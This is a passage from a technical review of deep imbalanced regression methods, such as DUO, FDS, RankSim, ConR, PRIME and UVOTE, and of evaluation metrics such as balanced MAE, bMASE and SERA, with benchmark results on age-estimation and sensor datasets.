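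Their method, decoupled uncertainty optimization (DUO), splits the loss in two:

$$L_{\text{mean}}=\tfrac12\big(1+w(y)\,\hat\sigma(x)\big)\,(y-\mu)^2,\qquad L_{\text{var}}=\frac{(y-\hat\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\log\sigma^2$$

Each loss treats the values with hats as fixed, and $w(y)$ is the inverse frequency of the target. A large $\sigma$ now strengthens the pull on the mean instead of weakening it. After a warm-up period, training adds a third term that arranges the features so that cases with overlapping Gaussians lie close together.

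| Dataset and method | Whole test set | Many-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgeDB-DIR, plain model | 7.75 | 6.74 | 13.38 |
| AgeDB-DIR, DUO | 7.45 | 6.98 | 9.92 |
| IMDB-WIKI-DIR, plain model | 7.83 | 7.05 | 25.55 |
| IMDB-WIKI-DIR, DUO | 8.42 | 7.75 | 22.94 |

DUO drops the integral that defines Balanced MSE, so it is a weighting method with an extra factor for uncertainty. That factor gives noisy measurements more weight, whereas the usual statistical advice is to give them less. If two measurements of the same quantity have variances of 1 and 9, their average has a variance of 0.9 with inverse-variance weights, 2.5 with equal weights and 5.1 with weights proportional to $\sigma$. Extra weight helps only where $\sigma$ is large because the network has not learned the case yet, and the network cannot distinguish this from noise, since $\sigma$ tracks the size of the error whatever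 its cause.

The ablations suggest that the improvement comes from the weights. With the feature term in place, splitting the loss without the weights gave a few-shot error of 12.23 years on AgeDB-DIR, no better than the 11.92 of the unsplit likelihood loss. Some of the paper's figures also need checking. Another of its tables gives DUO's few-shot error on AgeDB-DIR as 11.79 years, and for Balanced MSE it lists a geometric mean error (10.48) above the ordinary mean (9.69), which is impossible.

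Zhou and colleagues also tested the methods on 42,329 variants of a virus shell protein, predicting how well each variant works. The few-shot error was 7.37 for the plain model, 7.28 with Balanced MSE and 7.43 with Dist Loss, but 4.36 with smoothed weights and 4.11 with DUO. The difference may arise because, in this test, Balanced MSE and Dist Loss retrained only the last layer, while smoothed weights and DUO trained the whole network.

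## Changing the learned features or the architecture

Retraining only the last layer does not change the features, so fixing merged features requires changing the earlier layers. Some methods change the learned features directly, and others change the architecture.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PRIME*, state the aim as a condition on any three training examples. Write $z$ for an example's features and $d$ for a distance between feature vectors. Then the features are well ordered if

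$$|y_i-y_j|\le|y_i-y_k|\quad\text{implies}\quad d(z_i,z_j)\le d(z_i,z_k)$$

In a network that meets this condition, the features for a two-year-old are close to those for one- and three-year-olds and far from those for a 30-year-old. Plain networks don't meet it at rare ages, as the similarity between their features for toddlers and 30-year-olds showed.

No network can always order its features to match the targets, since a model whose only input is floor area must give the house by the lake the same features as any other house of its size. Better-ordered features can help only where the input contains information that the network has failed to extract, which is plausible for a photograph of a toddler. However, these methods don't treat rare targets as more common than they are, so they need not reduce accuracy on common targets.

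### Feature distribution smoothing

Feature distribution smoothing (FDS), the method of Yang and colleagues, corrects the features with a layer just before the output layer. It first sorts the training examples into target intervals, such as one-year age groups, and computes the mean $\mu_b$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_b$ of the features in each interval $b$. It then averages these statistics over neighbouring intervals with a kernel $k$, as label distribution smoothing does with counts:

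$$\tilde\mu_b=\sum_{b'}k(y_b,y_{b'})\,\mu_{b'},\qquad \tilde\Sigma_b=\sum_{b'}k(y_b,y_{b'})\,\Sigma_{b'}$$

Finally, it adjusts the features of each example to the smoothed statistics of its interval:

$$\tilde z=\tilde\Sigma_b^{1/2}\,\Sigma_b^{-1/2}\,(z-\mu_b)+\tilde\mu_b$$

Whitening subtracts the mean and multiplies by $\Sigma_b^{-1/2}$, which leaves uncorrelated features with variance 1. The other two operations, called re-colouring, give these features the smoothed covariance and mean.

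Suppose a feature has means of 1, 2, 9, 4 and 5 at ages one to five, and the 9 is an accident of having few photographs of three-year-olds. The kernel described earlier smooths that mean to 4.5. If smoothing also reduces the standard deviation at age three from 2 to 1, a three-year-old's value of 11, one standard deviation above the original mean, becomes 5.5, one standard deviation above the smoothed mean.

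The features change during training, so FDS keeps running averages of the statistics across epochs and holds the smoothed versions fixed within each epoch. The layer needs the true target to choose the interval, so it can't be used on new cases, and Yang and colleagues remove it after training. This is reasonable because the gap between the raw and smoothed statistics shrinks as the network learns. Without FDS, the features for age 0 were very similar to those for ages 40 to 80, but with it they were similar only to those for neighbouring ages.

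Smoothing removes random error better than shared error. Averaging five equally noisy means roughly halves their random error, but if the feature statistics for every age from 0 to 6 resemble those for age 30, averaging over two years on either side leaves that shared error in place. The covariance matrix at the rarest ages also has no inverse, as with LatentDiff's filter, so FDS needs a simpler version there, such as rescaling each feature separately.

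On IMDB-WIKI-DIR, FDS lowered the plain model's few-shot MAE from 26.33 to 24.12 years and barely changed its many-shot error, which went from 7.23 to 7.18. On AgeDB-DIR, square-root weights alone cut the plain model's few-shot error from 13.67 to 11.20 but raised its many-shot error from 6.62 to 7.16. When Yang and colleagues added FDS to the weights, the two errors fell to 9.98 and 7.10. Each of these results is a single figure with no measure of spread. When Lim and colleagues repeated the AgeDB-DIR comparison five times, FDS lowered the average few-shot error by 0.5 years instead of 1.2.

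### Ranking and contrastive methods

FDS links each age only to those within two years of it. Gong, Mori and Tung (2022), in *RankSim*, use the order of all ages. For each example $i$ in a batch, they rank the others by how close their targets are and again by how similar their features are, and penalize the difference:

$$L_{\text{RankSim}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(\mathrm{rank}^{y}_{ij}-\mathrm{rank}^{z}_{ij}\big)^2$$

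For example, if four people aged 1, 21, 25 and 70 are ranked by similarity to the 21-year-old, the 21-year-old should come first, the 25-year-old second, the one-year-old third and the 70-year-old fourth. If the features put the 70-year-old third and the one-year-old fourth, two ranks are off by one, and this example adds 0.5 to the loss.

Ranks change in jumps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gong and colleagues therefore shift the similarities according to the loss, rank them again, and use the difference between the two rankings as the gradient. They also draw the examples so that each target appears at most once, which gives rare ages more influence than their share of the data would.

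On IMDB-WIKI-DIR, RankSim lowered the plain model's many-shot error from 7.23 to 6.93 years and its few-shot error from 26.33 to 25.38. With smoothed weights, the many-shot error fell from 7.31 to 7.00, but the few-shot error barely changed, from 22.51 to 22.44. In percentage terms, error therefore fell at least as much at common ages as at rare ones. Gong and colleagues took the baseline figures from the original benchmark, so differences in training may account for part of the gains.

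Contrastive methods pull the features of some pairs of examples together and push those of others apart. Rank-N-Contrast, by Zha, Cao and colleagues (2023), pairs an example with a partner and pushes away every other example whose target is farther from the first example's target than the partner's is. Every example serves in both roles, so the features end up ordered by target. The method was designed for regression in general and does not account for label density. In five runs by Lim and colleagues, its overall error on AgeDB-DIR was 7.27 years, against 7.42 for square-root weights. It did worse than a plain model on the sensor data in *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*.

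*ConR* (Keramati, Meng and Evans, 2024) penalizes only features that are close when they should not be. Suppose a network predicts age 28 for a toddler and 30 for a 30-year-old. The predictions are similar but the labels are not, so ConR pushes their features apart. According to RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, the push is stronger when the labels are farther apart and when the example's age is rare.

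RBC Borealis reports particularly large gains from ConR on depth estimation, but later tests did not reproduce them. Across five runs, Lim and colleagues measured a few-shot root-mean-square error on indoor depth of 1.784 metres with ConR and 1.761 with Balanced MSE. Zhou and colleagues measured 1.869 with ConR and 1.867 with a plain model.

Zhou and colleagues also reran the age tests, again averaging five runs. Their table gives these few-shot errors in years.

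| Method | AgeDB-DIR | IMDB-WIKI-DIR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 13.38 | 25.55 |
| FDS | 12.14 | 24.35 |
| RankSim | 14.60 | 25.32 |
| ConR | 12.33 | 25.97 |

The FDS and RankSim figures for IMDB-WIKI-DIR are close to the original papers' figures without weights, so they probably show what the methods achieve on their own. None of the methods lowers the few-shot error by more than about 1.2 years, and two of the six results are worse than the plain model's. In the original benchmark, square-root weights lowered that error by two to four years.

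The feature term in DUO, the uncertainty method of Zhou and colleagues, is a newer contrastive loss. It measures how far the distributions around two targets overlap, using each example's stated uncertainty $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{BC}(i,j)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_i\sigma_j}{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y_i-y_j)^2}{4(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)}\right)$$

The overlap between two people aged 60 and 70 is 0.04 if both uncertainties are 2 years and 0.88 if both are 10. A loss term pulls together pairs whose overlap is above a threshold and pushes the rest apart, so an uncertain example has more neighbours to learn from. Adding this term to DUO's weighted loss lowered the few-shot error from 10.79 to 9.92 years on AgeDB-DIR and from 23.33 to 22.94 on IMDB-WIKI-DIR.

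### Fixed reference points: PRIME

RankSim and ConR compare examples only within a batch, and most batches contain no rare ages. With 64 photographs per batch, an age with ten photographs in IMDB-WIKI-DIR appears in about one batch in 300. Lim and colleagues therefore compare every example with a set of artificial reference points called proxies.

Each reference point $j$ has a target $u_j$ and a feature vector $v_j$. The targets are evenly spaced over the whole range whatever the label density. On AgeDB-DIR there are 20 of them, about five years apart. The feature vectors are parameters that training adjusts along with the network, through the loss

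$$L=L_{\text{reg}}+\lambda_p L_{\text{proxy}}+\lambda_a L_{\text{align}}$$

The first term is the ordinary regression loss. The second arranges the reference points:

$$L_{\text{proxy}}=\sum_{i\ne j}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}-\alpha\,|u_i-u_j|\,(1-\cos\theta_{ij})^2\right]$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is proportional to $e^{-\tau_t|u_i-u_j|}$ and $q_{ij}$ to $e^{-\tau_f d(v_i,v_j)}$, each scaled to sum to 1 over all pairs, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between $v_i$ and $v_j$. The logarithmic part is smallest when points with nearby targets have nearby features. The part after the minus sign lowers the loss when points with distant targets are separated by wide angles, which keeps them from crowding along one line. The loss uses no training examples, so label density cannot distort the arrangement.

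The third term ties each real example, with target $y$ and features $z$, to the reference points:

$$L_{\text{align}}=-\sum_j T_j\log A_j,\qquad T_j\propto e^{-\tau_t|y-u_j|},\quad A_j\propto e^{-\tau_f d(z,v_j)}$$

$T_j$ and $A_j$ each sum to 1 over the reference points. Suppose the points lie at multiples of five years and $\tau_t=0.5$. For a 24-year-old, $T$ is about 0.75 at 25, 0.17 at 20 and 0.06 at 30. The loss is lowest when the distances from the photograph's features to the reference points give the same proportions.

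This last step still depends on real photographs, and a reference point for toddlers has few of them. But the alignment loss has the form of a classification loss with one class per reference point, so standard corrections for rare classes apply. One correction divides each point's term by how often that point occurs in the batch. Another, a class-balanced weight, gives a point with ten photographs about ten times the weight of one with thousands.

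Lim and colleagues used square-root weights in every run, so their baseline is also weighted. The table gives MAE in years on AgeDB-DIR, with the standard deviation over five runs for the few-shot region.

| Method | Whole test set | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root weights | 7.42 | 6.78 | 8.55 | 10.71 ± 0.31 |
| FDS | 7.45 | 6.84 | 8.52 | 10.21 ± 0.22 |
| RankSim | 7.10 | 6.48 | 8.19 | 10.32 ± 0.14 |
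| ConR | 7.34 | 6.74 | 8.34 | 10.26 ± 0.25 |
| PRIME | 7.09 | 6.38 | 8.39 | 10.13 ± 0.36 |
| PRIME, batch-frequency weights | 7.06 | 6.67 | 7.27 | 9.91 ± 0.16 |
| PRIME, class-balanced weights | 7.12 | 6.61 | 8.07 | 9.29 ± 0.68 |

These gains did not increase the error at common ages. PRIME and RankSim reduced the many-shot error by 0.3 to 0.4 years, and even the versions of PRIME with extra weights stayed below the baseline. At rare ages, the four feature methods without extra weights are within 0.2 years of one another, which is less than most of their standard deviations. Repeating the training also does not remove the uncertainty caused by the small few-shot test group. On IMDB-WIKI-DIR, PRIME lowered the many-shot error from 6.98 to 6.73 and the few-shot error from 23.21 to 23.01. With batch-frequency weights, the few-shot error fell to 22.34.

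PRIME ordered the features much better. Lim and colleagues computed the rank correlation between feature similarity and age similarity on the test photographs. In the few-shot region it was 0.83 for PRIME, 0.61 for ConR and 0.59 for RankSim. The difference in error was at most 0.2 years, so better-ordered features seem to improve accuracy at rare ages only slightly. Adjusting the reference points during training also matters little. When each point was instead the average of the features assigned to it, the overall error was 7.10 years rather than 7.09.

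Lim and colleagues prove a bound on the error over evenly spread targets, but it multiplies the training loss by the largest ratio of the even density to the actual density. In IMDB-WIKI-DIR, an even spread would put about 1,000 photographs at each age, and the rarest age has one, so the bound is about a thousand times the training loss, which is too loose to be useful.

Dong and colleagues focus more on spreading out the features. They add one loss that makes the features for the whole target range fill the feature space and another that keeps them evenly spaced, so that common targets cannot take up most of the space.

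### Splitting the target range into classes

Another approach divides the target range into classes, trains the network to predict the class, and reports a typical value for that class. Corrections for rare classes then apply directly, and wide classes can pool scarce examples. However, reporting one value per class introduces rounding error. If targets are evenly spread within a class of width $w$ and the prediction is the midpoint, even a perfect classifier has an average absolute error of $w/4$, or 2.5 years for ten-year age classes.

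Suppose prices have no noise, so that a house sells for exactly 100 thousand euros plus 2 thousand per square metre, and the agency sorts its sales into price classes. Classes 50 thousand wide have an average rounding error of only 12.5 thousand, but they spread the ten large houses over four classes with two or three sales each. Ten classes of 100 sales each would be balanced, but the nine cheapest would be about 22 thousand wide, while the tenth would run from 400 to 800 thousand, with an average price of 520 thousand. A classifier that always chose the right class and predicted its average price would still underprice the large houses by 180 thousand on average.

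Xiong and Yao (2023), in *Deep Imbalanced Regression via Hierarchical Classification Adjustment*, combine classifiers with different class widths. Narrow classes limit the rounding error, but classifiers with a few wide classes are more reliable, so the method uses their probabilities to adjust those of the narrow classifiers. If a narrow classifier gives ages 2 and 30 similar probabilities and a wide one gives the under-tens a high probability, the combined prediction is age 2. Xiong and Yao then train a single classifier to reproduce the combined result while keeping the predicted ranges consistent.

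Xiong and Yao's method appears to improve only slightly on weighting. Its errors, which Lim and colleagues quote because the code is not public, are 6.86 years for many-shot ages and 10.90 for few-shot ages on AgeDB-DIR, and 6.91 and 22.96 on IMDB-WIKI-DIR. Both errors are slightly higher on AgeDB-DIR, and slightly lower on IMDB-WIKI-DIR, than those Lim and colleagues got by training with square-root weights. On AgeDB-DIR, the method, like weighting, had lower error than the original benchmark's plain model for rare ages and slightly higher error for common ages.

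A model can also use classification as a first step before regression. In *Leveraging Group Classification with Descending Soft Labeling for Deep Imbalanced Regression* (2025), Pu, Xu and colleagues gathered neighbouring ages into groups, trained the network to recognize the group, and gave different groups their own regression outputs, or experts. This avoids rounding error within a group. The network can still choose the wrong group, and an expert for people in their thirties is poorly suited to estimating a toddler's age. To penalize near misses less than distant ones, the method uses soft training labels, with the highest value for the correct group and values that fall symmetrically on both sides.

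*Injecting Distributional Awareness into MLLMs via Reinforcement Learning for Deep Imbalanced Regression* (2026) reports that this method has an error of 6.54 years on many-shot ages and 9.83 years on few-shot ages in AgeDB-DIR. Both errors are lower than the original plain model's, and the few-shot error is about the same as DUO's.

### Several experts

*Uncertainty Voting Ensemble for Imbalanced Deep Regression* (Jiang, Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues, 2023) introduces UVOTE, a method that chooses between experts without classifying first. The experts are separate outputs of one network and share its earlier layers. Each is trained with a different emphasis on rare targets and predicts both a value and an uncertainty. For a new case, UVOTE uses the value with the lowest predicted uncertainty. If three experts predict a child's age as 31 ± 9, 12 ± 8 and 6 ± 3 years, UVOTE returns 6.

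In principle, UVOTE avoids the compromise behind ordinary weighting, since the expert for common ages need not give up accuracy for rare ones. It works only if the experts' uncertainties are comparable. An expert that has memorized the few toddlers in its training data may predict a low uncertainty for every small face, and the rule favours the most overconfident expert. UVOTE has still transferred well to other data, with the lowest average error of six remedies on the sensor datasets.

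### Prediction from examples in context

IM-Context (Nejjar, Ahmed and Fink, 2024) does not train on the imbalanced data. Like TabPFN, it uses a network trained on synthetic regression problems, so its parameters are never fitted to the common ages. To predict the age of the person in a new photograph, the network reads the features and ages of similar training photographs. Label density still matters, because a toddler's nearest neighbours may be adults if the dataset has few toddlers or the features don't separate toddlers from adults.

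Those features came from CLIP, an image network that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web. Lim and colleagues ran PRIME five times on the same CLIP network and compared its average error with IM-Context's published errors. The table gives the MAE in years for the two networks that IM-Context uses, a version of GPT-2 and a prior-fitted network (PFN), both trained on synthetic tasks.

| Method, all with CLIP | AgeDB-DIR, many-shot | AgeDB-DIR, few-shot | IMDB-WIKI-DIR, many-shot | IMDB-WIKI-DIR, few-shot |
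|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM-Context, PFN | 5.61 | 10.49 | 8.71 | 16.33 |
| IM-Context, GPT-2 | 5.67 | 7.83 | 7.35 | 17.71 |
| PRIME | 5.46 | 5.57 | 5.98 | 16.28 |

With PRIME on CLIP, the gap between common and rare ages on AgeDB-DIR almost disappeared. Switching from ResNet-50 to CLIP lowered PRIME's few-shot error of 10.13 years by 4.6 years, several times the improvement from any feature method on the ResNet-50. It is unclear how much of the result is due to PRIME, because the comparison has no CLIP model fine-tuned with an ordinary loss. Unlike in-context prediction, PRIME also had the advantage of adjusting CLIP to the age data.

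The best AgeDB-DIR results of 2026 also suggest that pretraining helps. *Injecting Distributional Awareness into MLLMs* uses reinforcement learning, which rewards accurate answers, to train language models that can read images to state a person's age. In its best pair of results, a reward based only on each answer's error gave errors of 5.41 years for many-shot ages and 6.22 for few-shot ages. A reward designed to account for the distribution of targets gave 5.44 and 6.16. In a weaker pair, the second reward lowered the few-shot error more, from 7.58 to 6.75, but the many-shot error rose from 5.48 to 5.64.

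A network pretrained on many young and old faces depends less on the few in the training set. Pretraining can't correct wrong labels, though. On IMDB-WIKI-DIR, the few-shot error with CLIP is still about 16 years, and mislabeled ages probably account for some of that.

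## How the remedies compare when all are measured alike

Most remedies lower the error at rare targets and raise it at common ones. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on how much weight the metric gives each region, so two metrics can rank the same pair of models differently.

### Why the shot regions give no ranking

The limits of 20 and 100 training examples suit classes, which are fixed units, but an interval of a continuous target can be any width. An age with 60 photographs is medium-shot with one-year intervals. If the neighbouring ages have as many photographs, it is many-shot with two-year intervals and few-shot with three-month ones, although the data and the network are the same. Alahyari and Domaratzki similarly object to oversamplers that use an arbitrary threshold to divide continuous targets into rare and frequent.

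Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, applied the regions to sensor data and found that they often worked poorly. Every interval was many-shot for battery charge, and none was for tyre temperature. For PM2.5, the finest airborne dust, the few-shot region ran from about 300 to 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre, but most of its cases lay near 300, so the few-shot error mostly measured the mildest of the rare cases. That error was 160, lower than the average of 185 over the whole range when every interval counted equally.

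Even where the regions work, they give three separate errors and no rule for combining them. Puetz and colleagues invented models whose error depends only on the true target. One was poor at common values and very good at rare ones, and another was mediocre everywhere. The first has the lower average of the three regional errors, 2.13 against 2.88, but that average gives the few-shot region a third of the weight whether it covers a tenth of the target range or nine tenths.

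### Balanced MAE and its scaled form

Balanced MAE divides the target range into $K$ intervals of equal width, averages the absolute error within each, and then averages the results:

$$\text{bMAE}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1{n_k}\sum_{i\in\text{interval }k}|y_i-\hat y_i|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of test cases in interval $k$. The result is in the target's own units, so nobody can compare a heart-rate model with a dust model this way. Puetz and colleagues therefore divide it by the balanced MAE of a model that always predicts the median training target, $c$:

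$$\text{bMASE}=\frac{\text{bMAE}(f)}{\text{bMAE}(c)}$$

A value of 1 means that the model is no better than the constant, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose that house prices in the town are exactly 100 thousand euros plus 2 thousand per square metre, so that the three size bands are also three price intervals of equal width. The table compares the agency's earlier model with a corrected one that is somewhat less accurate on small houses but more accurate on large ones. Errors are in thousands of euros.

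| Price interval | Houses | Plain model | Corrected model | Always the median price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–400 | 900 | 20 | 25 | 51 |
| 400–600 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 189 |
| 600–800 | 10 | 150 | 90 | 389 |
| Ordinary MAE | | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| Balanced MAE | | 70 | 52 | 210 |
| bMASE | | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1 |

The plain model has the lower ordinary MAE, and the corrected model has the lower balanced MAE. Both metrics average the same three errors, but ordinary MAE weights them by how common each interval is in the test set, while balanced MAE weights them equally. An agency with a different mix of houses can use its own weights. The correction adds 5 thousand euros of error on each small house and removes 60 thousand on each large one, so it lowers average error if the agency sells more than one large house for every twelve small ones, compared with one for every ninety in the town.

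Puetz and colleagues combine results across datasets by taking the geometric mean of the bMASE values, so a method that halves the error on one dataset and doubles it on another scores the same as the plain model. The geometric mean also gives the same ranking whichever reference model the errors are divided by, which an arithmetic mean of ratios does not guarantee.

Weighting the intervals equally makes the score less precise. If a test set of 100 houses has 90 in the lowest price interval, nine in the middle and one at the top, the error on that one house gets a third of the weight in the balanced MAE. If errors vary equally in every interval, the balanced average is only about as precise as an ordinary average over eight houses. Puetz and colleagues use absolute errors for this reason, since an average of a few squared errors is even less stable because a single large miss dominates it.

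Puetz and colleagues set the width of the intervals with the Freedman–Diaconis rule, a standard formula for histograms that makes intervals narrower as the test set grows. They checked the resulting scores against a smooth version with no intervals, and the two agreed within 1 to 5 percent on simulated test sets of at least 2,000 cases. Their tyre dataset has only 280 test cases, so its balanced scores are less reliable.

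### SERA, the relevance-weighted score

Researchers who work with tables mostly use an older measure, the squared error-relevance area or SERA. Ribeiro and Moniz (2020), in *Imbalanced Regression and Extreme Value Prediction*, proposed it for tasks where the aim is to predict extreme values. It starts from a relevance function $\phi(y)$ like SMOTER's, which here states how much the user cares about each target value. For every threshold $t$, one adds up the squared errors of the cases with relevance of at least $t$, and SERA is the area under the resulting curve:

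$$\text{SERA}=\int_0^1\ \sum_{i:\,\phi(y_i)\ge t}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2\,dt=\sum_i\phi(y_i)\,(\hat y_i-y_i)^2$$

The second form follows because the sum includes case $i$ for every $t$ from 0 up to $\phi(y_i)$. SERA is therefore a sum of squared errors weighted by relevance, and it requires no cut-off between rare and common cases.

The result then depends on $\phi$. Ideally an expert supplies it, but most studies derive it from a box plot. Relevance rises smoothly from 0 at the median to 1 at the ends of the whiskers, which lie 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the quartiles. For the town's noise-free prices, the upper whisker ends at 533 thousand euros. A house at 400 thousand has a relevance of 0.35, and all 40 houses above 533 thousand have a relevance of 1.

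This assumes that only extreme values matter, so a price close to the median counts for very little even if it almost never occurs. It also assumes that all cases beyond the whisker count equally, so frequency matters again. Of the 40 fully relevant houses, 30 are medium-sized and can outweigh the ten large ones.

Puetz and colleagues tested how much each score depends on the mix of cases in the test set. They kept the errors of their invented models fixed and changed the distribution of test targets in steps from even to sharply peaked. For one model, SERA's standard deviation across the steps was about half its average, while balanced MAE's never exceeded 0.5 percent of its average. The models' ranking changed under SERA and ordinary MAE but not under balanced MAE. Puetz and colleagues say their criticism of scores that depend on the test mix applies only when the goal is uniform accuracy.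 Someone who knows the mix of cases a model will face wants a score that reflects it.

### Resampling on tables

In 2024, Avelino and colleagues, who wrote *Imbalanced Regression Pipeline Recommendation*, tested six kinds of model with six resampling methods, or no resampling, on 30 tabular datasets. No one had yet compared the neural-network remedies in this way. They scored the results with SERA and with a version of the F1-score that combines precision and recall but considers only cases above a relevance threshold.

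The comparison covered 180 pairings of dataset and model. Training on the original data gave the best F1-score in about 20 of them and the best SERA in 15. These counts support the group's conclusion that resampling is worthwhile less strongly than they appear to, because each of the seven options would win about 26 times by chance if all were equally good. The group could also tune the resampling methods' settings for SERA on held-out parts of the training data, whereas unaltered data has no settings to tune.

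The best method also differed between the two scores. Copying rare cases at random won 62 pairings on F1 and 26 on SERA. WERCS, which copies and deletes cases with probabilities that depend on their relevance, won 10 on F1 and 36 on SERA.

The kind of model mattered more than the resampling. Across all 42 combinations, a random forest on the original data had an average rank of 13.6 on SERA, and the best random forest with resampling ranked 8.7. The best combination with a support vector machine ranked 23.9 and the best with a small neural network 27.8, although both used resampled data. Some of the datasets are too small to support firm conclusions. Two have only ten rare cases, so in ten-fold cross-validation a test fold contains about one.

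The follow-up extended the comparison to 218 datasets. In the first study, resampling had changed which model was best in nearly half of the datasets, so choosing the model before the remedy can miss the best pair. The group trained a classifier to recommend a pair from a dataset's characteristics, such as its size and number of rare cases. Its recommendations scored higher on F1 than always choosing the most frequent winner. They also scored higher than three automatic model-selection tools and took about a fiftieth of the time, although those tools were at a disadvantage because they do not include resampling in their search. *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025) has since added a test on 10 synthetic and 42 real datasets with three kinds of model.

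### Nine sensor tasks

Researchers had mostly compared the neural-network remedies on photographs of faces. Puetz and colleagues report that their April 2026 review, *Deconstructing Deep Imbalanced Regression*, covered fifteen papers that propose such methods. Fourteen tested on images and only three on time series, and those three each used a different dataset. The group used the review's benchmark to pick six methods for a new comparison.

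The new comparison uses MUVIS, a collection of nine tasks in which a model infers a hard-to-measure quantity from sensors that are easier to install. The targets are dust concentrations in Beijing (two tasks), the sideways speed of a racing car (three tasks), tyre temperature, heart rate, the charge of a battery, and a concentration in a chemical plant. In Monterey, one of the car datasets, the data is 41 times as dense in the middle half of the targets as in the outermost fifth. In the battery dataset, it is only twice as dense.

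Puetz and colleagues used the same one-dimensional ResNet for every method on a given task and trained each method with ten random seeds. The seed determined the network's starting parameters, the order of the data and which tenth of the training set was used for validation. For all but the two methods that need their own training schedule, they minimized absolute error for 120 epochs and kept the version of the network with the lowest ordinary validation MAE.

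Ordinary MAE understated much of the plain model's error. On PM10, the coarser dust, ordinary MAE was 55 and balanced MAE was 242, 4.4 times as large. The ratio was 4.8 on PM2.5 and 3.4 on Monterey, but only about 1.1 for the battery. Above a PM10 concentration of 600, the network was hardly better than always predicting the median. Part of that error may be unavoidable because the upper tail is so noisy.

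The table gives the bMASE over all nine tasks. The last column shows the number of tasks on which a method had a lower average bMASE than the plain model.

| Method | bMASE, geometric mean | 95% interval | Tasks better than plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.216 | 0.190–0.242 | – |
| UVOTE | 0.173 | 0.166–0.182 | 7 |
| Smoothed weights | 0.200 | 0.177–0.223 | 8 |
| Square-root weights | 0.208 | 0.183–0.241 | 7 |
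| Focal-R | 0.214 | 0.194–0.233 | 5 |
| ConR | 0.234 | 0.191–0.282 | 4 |
| Rank-N-Contrast | 0.331 | 0.253–0.407 | 4 |

Four of the six methods beat the plain model, but only UVOTE, the ensemble that uses its most confident expert's prediction, has an interval entirely below the plain model's. Rank-N-Contrast, which orders the features before it trains an output layer, is clearly worse than the plain model. The simple weights do better than either method that reshapes the features. Smoothed weights produced the largest gain from reweighting on PM10, where bMASE fell from 0.687 to 0.477, but errors at ordinary concentrations grew.

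A single task can change these averages a lot. On Monterey, UVOTE cut the bMASE from 0.251 to 0.085, and without that task its overall advantage would shrink from 20 to 11 percent. Rank-N-Contrast had eleven times the plain model's error on the battery task, and without that task it would be about 20 percent worse than the plain model overall, instead of 53 percent worse.

A result in the same paper's appendix matters more than the ranking. Puetz and colleagues also trained the plain ResNet with squared error instead of absolute error, and its bMASE was 0.174, level with UVOTE. It improved on the absolute-error version in seven of the nine tasks, and on Monterey and heart rate it achieved most of UVOTE's gain.

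This is probably because rare cases with large errors affect the parameters more under squared error than under absolute error. These runs followed the original MUVIS training procedure, and its creators had chosen the network's size and other settings for that procedure. The loss may therefore not be the only difference, although Puetz and colleagues attribute the change to it. They did not combine the remedies with squared error, so it is unknown whether any of the six would improve on a plain model with a better choice of ordinary loss.

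### Differences that come from chance

For each interval of the target, Puetz and colleagues calculated how much the MAE varied between the ten seeds. It varied more in intervals with fewer cases, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.95 depending on the task. For the best remedy on each task, the correlation was about as strong as the plain model's, or stronger. On Monterey, UVOTE was more accurate and less variable overall than the plain model, but its MAE still varied more where there were fewer cases.

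Some of this pattern would appear even if the network were equally unstable everywhere, because errors fluctuate less when averaged over 200 test cases than over two. But the sharp minima that Liu and colleagues found for rare ages suggest that networks are less stable at those ages. The cause matters little for comparing methods, because either way the rare-target error that the papers report is their least repeatable number.

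In the tests by Lim and colleagues, the few-shot error of the weighted baseline on AgeDB-DIR had a standard deviation of 0.31 years between runs. If two methods vary that much and each is trained once, their results have to differ by about 0.9 years for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Many gains reported from single runs, particularly for methods that reorder the features, are around that size or smaller. Averaging five runs of each method lowers this threshold to between 0.4 and 0.5 years, which is still larger than the gaps between the four feature methods in those tests.

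Running more seeds does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from which rare cases are in the test set. The sensor comparison used the same test set for all ten seeds, so the intervals in the table reflect only random variation in training. If the rarest dust episodes had fallen on different days, all the scores would have changed, perhaps by different amounts for different methods.

Tuning also complicates the comparison. Puetz and colleagues tuned each method separately for each task, using one seed and choosing the setting with the best balanced MAE on the validation data. There were 18 candidate settings for Focal-R, 16 for ConR and none to tune for the plain model. If 18 settings were equally good, the best-scoring one would look about 1.8 standard deviations better than average by luck alone. The researchers then retrained the chosen setting with ten seeds and scored it on separate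 test data, which removes most of that luck from the reported result. The chosen setting can still be a poor one, especially on the tyre data, where the validation set has about 140 cases and the sparsest intervals can have one or none. When researchers pick settings by the test score, the luck stays in the published figure, and it is largest for the few-shot region because that score varies most.

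Such problems may have inflated reported progress on age estimation as a whole. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, Paplhám and Franc (2023) tested specialized age-estimation methods under one common procedure. Earlier papers had reported steady improvement for a decade, but Paplhám and Franc found the differences between methods negligible compared with other influences on the result, and they attributed the discrepancy to inconsistent benchmarking. The methods they tested were not designed for uneven data, so the finding does not carry over directly, but it fits the results on the imbalanced age benchmarks, where a better pretrained network helped more than any feature method.

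### When equal weight is the right weight

Balanced MAE and the shot regions both group cases by their outcome, so the forecaster's dilemma applies to them, and an exaggerated forecast can score better than an honest one.

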